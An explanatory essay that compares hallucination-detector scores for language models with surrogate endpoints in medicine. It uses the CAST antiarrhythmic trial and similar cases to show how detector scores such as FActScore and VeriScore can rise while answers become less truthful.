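# Treating hallucination detector scores as surrogate endpoints for truthfulness

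## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and the drugs that misled doctors

Language models sometimes state things that are false or that the documents they were given do not support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Finding them by hand is slow and expensive, so developers have built hallucination detectors, which automatically flag or score them in a model's output. The detector score summarizes a detector's results for a set of outputs. Throughout, a higher score means fewer flagged statements.

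A developer can run a detector before and after changing a model, see the rate of flagged statements fall, and announce that the model has become more truthful. OpenAI made a similar inference when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model in ChatGPT. It reported that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about fields such as medicine and law, and presented this figure, from internal evaluations, as a gain in factuality. The conclusion may well be right, but it needs an argument, because the number of flagged claims and the truth of the answers are different quantities.

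Doctors often judge a drug by its effect on a blood test or heart tracing because the outcome they care about takes too long to observe. This sometimes works, but in one famous case it helped put many people on drugs that raised their risk of death.

### The vocabulary of a trial

A doctor who prescribes a heart drug usually wants the patient to live longer. Survival is then the true endpoint, the outcome that matters. A surrogate endpoint is a cheaper or faster measure that researchers use in its place to judge whether the drug works. Many surrogates are biomarkers, measurable signs in the body such as blood sugar or heart rhythm.

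To find out what a drug does, researchers compare two groups of patients, called arms. One arm takes the drug, and the other usually takes a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to the arms at random. *Hard, harder, hardest*, an article on the difficulty of finding surrogates, explains that this spreads every other patient characteristic evenly between the arms on average, including those nobody has thought to measure. If the arms' outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the drug is the cause.

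The treatment effect is the average difference in a measure between the two arms. If 8 patients in 100 die on the drug and 4 in 100 die on placebo, the treatment effect on mortality is four percentage points, in the wrong direction. A trial has a separate treatment effect for each thing its investigators measure. With S for the surrogate and Y for the true endpoint, both scored so that higher is better, the two that matter here are

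- effect on the surrogate = average S in the drug arm − average S in the placebo arm
- effect on the true endpoint = average Y in the drug arm − average Y in the placebo arm

Randomisation makes the difference in the surrogate, S, between groups a trustworthy estimate of the drug's effect on S. The drug's effect on the true outcome, Y, remains unknown unless somebody measures Y. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes the usual situation, in which an earlier study measured both S and Y, a new study measures only S, and the investigators want to know whether the new treatment could be doing unseen harm.

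### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages both the heart muscle and the electrical system that times the heartbeat. Many survivors go on to have extra beats, in which the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, contracts before it has filled. By the 1980s cardiologists had two good reasons to fear these beats. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with more extra beats had a death rate about four times as high. An extra beat can also trigger ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical state that soon kills unless the patient gets an electric shock.

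Doctors also had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats more effectively than older medicines did and that patients tolerated better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for serious arrhythmias (irregular heart rhythms), but physicians were also giving them to people with milder ones. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of them by April 1989. Doctors had been treating extra beats since before these drugs existed. The review *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* dates the practice to the late 1960s, when hospitals first installed continuous heart monitors, and counts two decades of treatment without evidence from trials.

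Not everyone agreed. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, draws on a history of the episode by the philosopher Bennett Holman. According to Holman, the cardiologist Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. The FDA and the drug companies then held a conference on whether approval should require evidence of fewer deaths or only of suppressed beats. The chair had industry support and, according to Holman, prevented critical discussion. The FDA accepted the surrogate even though several of its own staff said that suppressing the beats would not necessarily benefit patients. Holman's reading of the motives is open to dispute, but earlier trials had indeed not shown that such drugs reduced sudden or cardiac death, as DeMets and Friedman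 note.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial to settle the matter. A pilot study in about 500 patients had already confirmed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed extra beats, with no sign of major toxicity. The full trial, CAST, began enrolling in June 1987. Its participants had survived a heart attack, had hearts that pumped less strongly than normal, and had at least six extra beats an hour with few or no symptoms.

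Before randomisation, every patient took one or more of the active drugs during a run-in period. According to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this stage. The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to stay on the drug that had worked or switch to a matching placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. CAST was about as favourable a test of the surrogate as anyone could design, because the investigators had already seen the drug suppress extra beats in every person they randomised.

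The investigators expected the drugs to help, so they chose a one-sided test for benefit only. They planned to randomise 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden death. The independent board monitoring the data asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the plan required. It also added an advisory boundary for harm, though DeMets and Friedman say its members did not expect to need one.

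In September 1988 the board saw its first figures, with the arms labelled only as Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one arm and 19 among 571 in the other. The members judged 22 deaths too few to act on and chose not to learn which arm was which. The gap grew over the winter. In March 1989 the board unblinded itself and ordered a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths. In April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. Only about 15% of the expected sudden deaths had occurred by then. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times the rate on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.6 to 4.5.

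The final count came two years later, in *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991).

| Event, over an average of 10 months | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Death from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
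| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The totals include eight people, seven of them on a drug, whom doctors revived after their hearts stopped. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*, a summary for clinicians, expresses the difference as one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated.

Most of the excess came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Statisticians have since named this pattern the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. A wider set of easy measurements would not have revealed the harm either. The final report found that the arms differed only in deaths and near-deaths, and not in fainting, heart failure, angina, repeat heart attacks or non-fatal rhythm disturbances.

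It is less clear why the drugs killed people. The 1991 report called the mechanism unknown. Maloney, writing soon after the trial stopped, pointed out that drugs of this kind can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make fibrillation more likely when part of the heart is short of blood. A recent review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the excess deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply left by the heart attack, at a time when few patients had their blocked arteries reopened. If that is right, the finding may not apply to patients with other heart conditions. Another review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors have applied the CAST finding too broadly. Even so, the trial's comparison is very strong evidence that the drugs increased deaths among its patients.

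The moricizine part of the trial continued because few patients had died on that drug and the results slightly favoured it. The investigators now randomised the run-in period too. In the original design, everyone took an active drug during the run-in, so nobody could tell whether the first days of treatment were dangerous. The new design showed that they were, with 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo in two weeks, by the final count. The board ended the trial in July 1991, when the main comparison had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit.

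### A surrogate that disappointed and one that held up

CAST is the most widely cited case, but the wider record of surrogate endpoints is mixed. Hsiao and colleagues compare two newer drugs. The FDA approved one of them, aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced visible plaque, a protein deposit in patients' brains that served as the surrogate. Later results did not establish that patients were any better off, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

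Regulators approved Jardiance, a drug for type 2 diabetes, in 2014 because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease, so patients who took it in the meantime benefited from the decision to accept a surrogate. Lower glucose may not be what prevented those deaths, since a drug can have several effects, and the next glucose-lowering drug may not have the same benefit. A good result on a surrogate can come before a real benefit or before none, and a doctor cannot tell which to expect from that result alone.

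### Why surrogates fail

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets published an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that sorted the failures by their causes. Their scheme, which DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, reproduces as a set of diagrams, starts from the situation in which a surrogate has the best chance of working. The disease changes the surrogate, the surrogate changes the outcome, and the drug acts at the start of that chain:

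disease → surrogate → true endpoint

If the only path to the outcome runs through the surrogate, and the drug has no other effect that matters, then any benefit to the patient must also appear in the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets described four ways these conditions can fail.

**The surrogate is off the causal path.** The disease causes the surrogate and, separately, the outcome. The surrogate therefore predicts which patients will die, but changing it doesn't change their risk. Extra heartbeats may partly fit this pattern. The review of premature ventricular complexes notes that in some people they may be a marker of underlying heart disease. A scarred heart would then cause both the extra beats and the deaths, and a drug that suppressed the beats would not repair the scar.

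**The disease has several paths to the outcome, and the drug blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate.** That path may account for only a small part of the harm. If so, a large improvement in the surrogate produces a small improvement in survival, or one too small to detect. Aducanumab's record would fit this pattern if plaque were one of many contributors to dementia. The record alone cannot show whether that is true, because it is equally consistent with plaque being a by-product of the disease.

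**The drug works by a path that bypasses the surrogate.** In this case, the surrogate fails to show a real benefit. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, had improved survival in heart attack patients with extra beats, and Maloney observed that the improvement seemed unrelated to suppressing those beats. Ranking the drugs of the 1980s by suppression could easily have put encainide above the beta blockers. Hsiao and colleagues report that researchers generally worry less about missing a benefit than about approving a harmful drug. That is understandable, but patients who go without an effective treatment are also harmed.

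**The drug affects the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease process.** This category includes side effects and probably best describes CAST, where the drugs suppressed one kind of abnormal rhythm and seem to have provoked another. Sodium fluoride, once a hopeful treatment for thinning bones, may be a second example. DeMets reports that in a trial of 202 postmenopausal women, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 163 vertebral fractures against 136 in the placebo arm, and 72 fractures elsewhere against 24.

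A single drug can fall under more than one of these headings. Even when a surrogate is on the right causal pathway, researchers often do not know how much, or for how long, a treatment has to change the biomarker before patients notice a difference, as *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* points out.

All four failures can occur even when the surrogate correlates strongly with the outcome. Patients with many extra beats die more often than those with few, but finding out whether a drug reduces deaths requires comparing similar patients with and without it. Cardiologists in the 1980s had plenty of evidence for the correlation but almost none from such comparisons. DeMets adds that success with one drug does not guarantee success with the next, even within the same class.

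### From drugs to language models

In the comparison with language models, an intervention is any change to an AI system, such as new training, a rewritten prompt, or retrieval, which lets the model look things up before it answers.

| Drug trial | Comparison of two AI systems |
|---|---|
| Drug | Intervention |
| Patient | A prompt and the model's answer to it |
| Drug arm and placebo arm | The system with the intervention and without it |
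| Biomarker | Detector score |
| Survival | Truthfulness of the answers |
| Record of who died | Reference labels: costly, trusted verdicts, usually from people who check the sources |

Researchers have started to use the medical vocabulary when evaluating language models. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat the cheap grades that one language model gives another as surrogates for an expensive trusted verdict, and warn that uncorrected grades can rank systems in the wrong order. A counterpart to encainide would be a round of training that removes the clumsy errors a detector catches but makes the model more prone to fluent, specific errors that the detector misses. The detector score would rise even as users read more falsehoods.

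The analogy does strain in places. A biomarker usually lies on the path of the disease or close to it. An extra heartbeat happens in a living heart, before the death it might contribute to, and a cardiologist can reason about how the one leads to the other. A detector score is a second measurement of an answer that is already finished. Swapping in a different detector would change the score and leave every sentence of the answer as it was. In the notation above, the picture is always

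answer → detector score

answer → truthfulness

with no arrow from the score to the truth. This is the layout of a surrogate that sits off the causal path. It does not condemn detectors, since a thermometer does not cause fever either and is still useful. But it changes what a defence of the score has to establish. Nobody can argue that raising the score makes answers true in the way that lowering blood pressure might spare an artery. The defence has to be that the detector tracks the truth about equally well in both arms, and an intervention that changes how the model writes could easily upset that. (Matters differ again when developers train a model on the score itself, because the score then does shape later answers.)

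The other large difference is that AI researchers don't have to wait for the true endpoint. Hsiao and colleagues distinguish surrogates that arrive earlier than the true endpoint from surrogates that are available at the same time but cost less. Blood glucose in the Jardiance case was the early kind. Their example of the cheaper kind is a blood test for fatty liver disease, which can replace a biopsy that doctors could perform the same day but would rather avoid, especially in children. Detector scores are also the cheaper kind, because someone can check an answer as soon as it exists. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, a trusted label cost 16 times as much as a cheap score, which is a reason to buy only a few labels but hardly justifies buying none. The cardiologists of the 1980s had to wait to learn who would survive. A developer who reports only a detector score has usually chosen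 to save money, although for some questions, such as those in law or medicine, the right expert may be scarce as well as expensive.

AI researchers also have an advantage over drug researchers because they can send the same prompt to both versions of a system and compare the answers directly. A patient in a drug trial takes either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees how the same person would have fared in the other arm.

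The true endpoint, however, is harder to measure for truthfulness than it was in CAST. The CAST board could ask its clinics to search for missed deaths and trust the resulting count. Researchers can measure truthfulness only through reference labels, and the people who supply them can make mistakes or disagree. A single answer may also mix true and false claims, or contain no claims because the model declined to answer. A refusal contains nothing false but may not help the person who asked, so researchers have to decide how to count refusals before they compare the arms.

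## What hallucination detectors measure and how they are checked

Hallucination detectors use different signals. Some search for evidence on the web or in a document, while others look for signs that the model was guessing, without checking what the answer says. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort dozens of detectors by the signal they use, and five kinds matter most here.

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | What counts against the answer |
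|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | The answer, plus an encyclopedia or web search | A verdict on each claim and the share supported | The search finds no support |
| Source classifier | The answer and the document it should rest on | A support score, or labels on words | The document contradicts or lacks the statement |
| Repeated sampling | Several answers by one model to one question | A measure of disagreement | The answers differ in meaning |
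| Activation probe | The model's internal activity on the answer | A probability of error | The activity resembles that of earlier wrong answers |
| Language model as judge | The question, the answer, instructions and sometimes a reference answer | A verdict or grade | Whatever the judge model finds wrong |

Hallucination can mean a lack of factuality, where an answer conflicts with real-world facts, or a lack of faithfulness, where the source document does not support the answer. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. If the source does not give that date, the addition counts as a hallucination even if it is true. An answer can also be faithful but false if it repeats an error in the source document.

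### Checking claims against evidence

FActScore set the pattern for long answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. One verdict per sentence would lose a lot, so the detector works on smaller units:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each.
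2. A search program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact.
3. A language model reads the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?". If "True" is the likelier reply, the fact counts as supported.
4. The answer's score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts. The system's score is the average over the prompts it answered.

The result estimates factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. The average weights every fact equally and excludes abstentions. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies because Wikipedia covers people well and rarely contradicts itself about them. Even in a biography, a paragraph can present true facts about two people as if they described one person. A variant in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) therefore groups the facts by distinguishable person before checking them.

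SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the approach beyond biographies. It rewrites claims that contain vague references, drops those irrelevant to the prompt, and looks for evidence with a search engine. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both earlier methods assume every statement is checkable, which is not true of advice or opinion. Their detector, VeriScore, goes through an answer sentence by sentence and extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim becomes a Google query, and a model compares the claim with the results. *VeriFastScore* (2025) counts 23 claims in an average answer of 14 sentences, so this process is slow, taking about 60 calls to models and search engines and 100 seconds.

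All three detectors treat missing support as a sign of falsehood. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it.

When the application supplies its own document, as in summarization, a classifier can compare the answer directly with that document. It scores how well the document supports the answer, or marks the words that lack support. It needs no web search, but it cannot detect an error that the model copied from the document.

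### Looking for signs of a guess

Semantic entropy rests on the idea that a model repeats an answer it knows and varies an answer it is making up. A program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" fall together. In its simplest form, with p as the share of replies in a group, the measure is

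entropy = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over the groups. Ten replies that agree give an entropy of 0. Five of one kind and five of another give 0.69, and ten different replies give 2.30. To turn this into a detector score, one reverses the scale so that less disagreement is better.

This procedure doesn't check answers against evidence, so it misses errors that the model makes every time. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of two musicians recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton, even though the second clue rules him out. The researchers suspect that it had learned to link the record label more strongly with Clapton than with Rod Stewart, the right answer. An error with this kind of cause could appear in all ten replies, which would give an entropy of zero.

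Probes use a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and the next layer uses as the model processes text. Researchers record the activations for answers they have already labelled as right or wrong, then fit a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two apart. Related "geometric" methods skip the labels and calculate a statistic such as how widely the activations spread out. Belikova and Rykov note that such signals are often specific to one layer and one saved version of a model. This makes it harder to compare two arms when the intervention is new training, because training changes the activations too, and a probe fitted to the old model may not measure the same thing in the new one. Some of these methods can instead run on a separate model that processes both arms' answers, but the signal then comes from that model's activations rather than those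 of the system being tested.

The last kind, a judge, is the simplest to set up. It is a language model instructed to assess whether an answer is correct. If the prompt contains a reference answer or documents, the judge can compare the answer with them; otherwise it can use only what it learned in training. Many claim checkers also use judges to verify claims, so they share the judges' weaknesses.

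### What should count as truthful

The truthfulness of a model's answers can mean at least four things. The most common meaning is the share of asserted claims that are false, which is one minus factual precision. A second is the number of correct and relevant facts that reach the user. A third is the number of errors, weighted by the harm they could do. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a test of AI-written scientific papers, partly does this by grading contradictions as major, such as a fabricated result, or minor, such as imprecise wording. The fourth is what readers believe after reading the answer.

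Suppose two systems answer a question about a painkiller. System A makes 10 claims. Nine are true and relevant, including a warning for people with kidney disease, and one gives a maximum dose ten times too high. System B makes 20 claims. Sixteen are true and relevant, and four give wrong dates in the drug's history. System B leaves out the kidney warning.

| Endpoint | System A | System B | Better |
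|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are false | 10% | 20% | A |
| Correct, relevant facts | 9 | 16 | B |
| Harm, at 10 points for the dose error and 1 for each wrong date | 10 | 4 | B |
| Readers who know that kidney patients should take care | Most | Few | A |

The example is artificial, but Min and colleagues found a milder version of it. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same factual precision on biographies, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per answer and ChatGPT gave 37. The GPT-4 biographies would therefore have contained roughly 60% more true statements and 60% more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the endpoint is precision, the number of true statements or the number of false ones.

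A popular compromise folds the first two endpoints into one number. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

- precision P = S / T
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Someone has to choose K, the number of correct facts a good answer should contain. With K at 16, System A scores 0.69 and System B scores 0.89. With K at 9, A scores 0.95 and B still scores 0.89, so the ranking reverses even though neither answer has changed. Real choices of K vary more than this. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on one benchmark with K at 64, and 66.4 with K at 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of supported claims across the models being compared, according to *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

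Readers' beliefs are the hardest endpoint to measure, and verdicts on individual claims may be a poor guide to them. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores high on precision but mentions only that she lost her place in the line of succession, not how she regained it. Model judges can miss such problems too. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies notes that AI systems write for later use, which can turn a rumour into a fact. Asked whether a note would mislead a later reader, a model judge missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human labeller had flagged. The reason it gave was that the note had preserved the core fact. The test used one wording of the question and two models, and the larger model did somewhat better.

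No endpoint is right for every purpose, but a study needs to choose one before comparing the arms. Min and colleagues recommend reporting precision with the abstention rate and the number of facts per answer, which seems a sensible minimum.

### Agreement with labels on single outputs

Developers usually validate a detector by counting how often it agrees with reference labels on a set of already labeled outputs. For detectors that give a graded score, the usual measure is AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a higher hallucination score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

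Belikova and Rykov argue that such a figure depends on both the detector and the benchmark. Some benchmarks collect errors that models made in ordinary use, and others insert errors on purpose, which may leave traces that a detector can pick up. The unit in which a benchmark marks errors also affects the score. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether errors are marked by character, word, name or sentence.

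The labels can also be bad. Many studies of short answers have used ROUGE, which measures word overlap, to label an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels from ROUGE and from a language model judge with the consensus of three human annotators on 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled wrong were wrong according to the annotators, compared with 74% for the language model judge. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so both might look better on ordinary data.

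Replacing ROUGE with the judge changed how well the detectors appeared to perform. For Mistral 7B on one set of questions, the AUROC of a detector that uses the probabilities the model gave to its own words fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first detector's AUROC hardly changed, so the size of the drop depends on the model.

Answer length accounts for some of the detectors' apparent ability to identify wrong answers, which tended to be longer in these data. When the prompt included worked examples, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers, used as a detector on its own, reached an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 of semantic entropy. In another test, the researchers duplicated sentences in the answers, which added no information, and AUROC against the ROUGE labels rose from 0.85 to 0.96. These were small models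 answering short questions, but a detector that partly measures length would register any intervention that shortened a model's answers as an improvement, whether or not the answers became more accurate.

Geometric methods have a similar problem. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote correct answers to questions in arithmetic, history and word counting, then introduced one kind of flaw at a time. They fed the results to Llama 3.1 8B and calculated three statistics from its activations and its attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. With the subjects mixed, the AUROC for separating off-topic answers from correct ones was 0.81 to 0.96, but for the most severe factual errors it was only 0.56 to 0.60. On two of the three statistics, self-contradictory answers scored as more trustworthy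 than correct ones.

The statistics did much better within arithmetic alone, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.92, because they varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues largely corrected for this by comparing each answer with copies that contained slightly different numbers. This raised the AUROC for even the mildest errors to between 0.89 and 0.96, but the method requires knowing which words contain the answer.

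A good judge should keep its verdict when only the style of an answer changes, and change it when the answer starts to claim more than the evidence allows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on both in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Some edits changed only format, tone or word order. Others made a scientific claim overreach, for instance by changing a statement that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to say that it improves performance in all basins, or does so "substantially and consistently". *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) had already combined these two kinds of edit, but Chen and colleagues had three people confirm what each edit did to the claim.

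With thresholds set so that every judge kept at least 90% of its verdicts under harmless edits, the judges kept 94.5% on average. They changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. The rate was 38% for edits that widened a claim, 26% for edits that made it more confident, and 21% for edits that deleted a hedge such as "may". These edits changed the scope or strength of a claim without changing its facts, so the judges may well be better at catching factual errors such as a wrong date. But if an intervention taught a model to drop its hedges, most of these judges would rarely flag the change.

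High agreement with human labels does not rule out such blindness. Chen and colleagues also examined MT-Bench, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better. A program given only surface features such as length and punctuation reproduced 67% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. Those votes concern general quality rather than hallucination, but a hallucination detector can likewise match many labels without measuring hallucination.

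### An audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods meant to make models more factual, found little benefit on a shared test, and then examined the measurements. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six systems, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The sample contained equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected.

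VeriScore agreed with the annotators' consensus on 84% of the claims. The annotators agreed with each other on only 78%, and both thought 24 of the 300 were not claims. Some of VeriScore's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It rejected many supported claims, so its precision figures are probably too low. If these rates are taken at face value, a reported precision of 35% becomes about 57% after correction (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). If the error rates were the same in both arms of a comparison, they would shrink the measured difference without reversing it. Unequal rates are a greater danger. If wrong rejections were more common in one arm, perhaps because that system writes about subjects the search engine covers badly, the scores could differ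 even when both systems are equally truthful.

Amatya and colleagues also scored the same answers again under different rules.

| Change to the measurement | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| The subject's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search | Precision fell by about 20 points for systems that gave long answers, and their ranking changed |
| Another model as judge of short answers | Up to a third of the labels changed on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions |
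| A different set of models to calculate K | F1@K moved by more than 0.1 |
| Irrelevant claims removed | Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests |
| Answers without claims left out instead of scored as zero | The precision of one very terse system rose from 0.10 to 0.78 |

The evidence source, the judge and K each changed the results more than any of the five training methods did. The measurement was also noisy when the rules stayed the same, since two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Among the removed claims on which the annotators agreed, the relevance filter was right to remove only 55%, so the drops in that row are upper limits.

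By contrast, the earlier *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's web search with a Wikipedia search and reported very little effect, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The two findings are compatible because FactAlign's program could search Wikipedia broadly, while Amatya and colleagues allowed only the article about the person in question. The average, which is what developers report, can also shift a lot even when the correlation is high.

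### From single outputs to a difference between systems

Min and colleagues had human scores for three whole systems as well as for individual facts, so their data allow a more direct test. Two automatic versions of FActScore did well, one that used ChatGPT to verify the facts and one that combined a smaller Llama model with a second check based on word probabilities.

| System | Human score | ChatGPT version | Llama version |
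|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 47.6 | 41.1 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| Perplexity's search assistant | 71.5 | 72.3 | 61.6 |

The ChatGPT version judged individual facts more accurately than the Llama version, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which inflated its overall score. The Llama version made more mistakes, but on two of the three systems they roughly cancelled out, so its score was closer to the human one. For those two systems, choosing the detector with better agreement on single facts would have given the worse estimate.

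Both versions of the automatic score put the systems in the right order, but they estimate treatment effects less reliably. From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, the human score rises by 15.8 points and the automatic scores by 17.5 and 17.6. From ChatGPT to the search assistant, the human score rises by 13.2 points, the ChatGPT version by 7.2 and the Llama version by 2.9. The detectors missed between about half and four fifths of this second improvement because their errors changed along with the system that wrote the answers. Even high agreement on single outputs does not yet show that a change in the score reflects a change in truthfulness.

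## How a detector score can improve while answers get worse

The surrogate paradox, which cardiologists met in CAST, can affect hallucination detectors too. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined it formally. Let S now stand for the detector score and Y for truthfulness, and call the system without the intervention the control arm and the system with it the treated arm. The paradox occurs when three things are true together:

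- average S is higher in the treated arm than in the control arm
- S and Y are positively associated
- average Y is lower in the treated arm than in the control arm

The 2007 definition has a stricter middle condition, which requires that raising the surrogate cause the true endpoint to improve. Raising a detector score doesn't make an existing answer more truthful, so the looser condition is the relevant one for detectors. Even when the strict condition holds, a treatment that improves the surrogate can either improve or worsen the true endpoint.

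### Why a strong correlation is not enough

Suppose that the percentage of true claims in an answer always equals its detector score in the control arm, and always equals 0.8 times the score in the treated arm. If the average score is 70 in the control arm and 80 in the treated arm, average truthfulness falls from 70% to 64% with treatment. The correlation between score and truthfulness is still perfect within each arm.

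*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) makes this argument with a graph. When the correlation is perfect, the points for patients in each trial arm lie on a straight line relating the surrogate to the outcome. The correlation measures how closely the points follow their own arm's line, but inferring the outcome from the surrogate requires both arms to share the same line.

The paper's medical example is a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer. Fewer men had prostate cancer on the drug than on placebo, but high-grade cancer, the more dangerous kind, was more common on the drug. These findings do not settle whether deaths rose or fell, but a count of cancers would have been a poor surrogate for deaths because the average cancer did not carry the same risk in both arms. Flagged claims can also differ in how much harm they are likely to cause. If an intervention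 removes many wrong dates and adds a few wrong drug doses, the number of flags falls while the expected harm goes up.

In a 2013 *Biometrics* article, Tyler VanderWeele set out conditions sufficient to exclude the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) presents them as questions about a treatment. Might it harm the outcome by a path that avoids the surrogate? Might another factor explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Might the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate only in others? If the answer to all three is "probably not", an investigator can trust the surrogate more. A "yes" means only that the paradox could happen. The answers are judgements that depend on how well the investigator understands the treatment.

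### Harm that the detector does not register

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, and doctors long assumed that it would protect the heart too. But a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* suggests that this happened because the therapy makes blood clot more easily. Lowering cholesterol may still have helped, but a harmful effect that did not act through cholesterol outweighed that benefit.

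*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on surrogates for survival, describes an ideal in which the treatment's whole effect on survival passes through the surrogate. A detector score can never meet that ideal because it measures an answer that is already finished. It is more useful to ask whether the intervention changes the truth of the answers without changing anything the detector examines.

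A source classifier's score can improve while answers get worse, because the classifier misses errors copied from the source. For example, a developer might update a system that answers from a company's documents so that it follows them more closely, but also switch it to a larger collection with more outdated pages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that match the document | 90% | 97% |
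| Matching claims that are true | 95% | 85% |
| All claims that are true | 85.5% | 82.5% |

The table assumes that all unsupported claims are false and that the classifier makes no mistakes. The classifier's score rises by 7 points while truthfulness falls by 3. A better classifier would not help, so the developer would also have to check the documents.

### A common cause of high scores and true answers

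A model writing about a famous physicist gets most facts right because they appeared many times in its training data, and a claim checker finds plenty of pages that support its claims. For an obscure physicist, the model makes more mistakes and the search finds less evidence, so the checker flags more claims, both true and false. Detector scores and accuracy are therefore correlated across topics, even if the checker can barely distinguish true claims from false ones within a topic.

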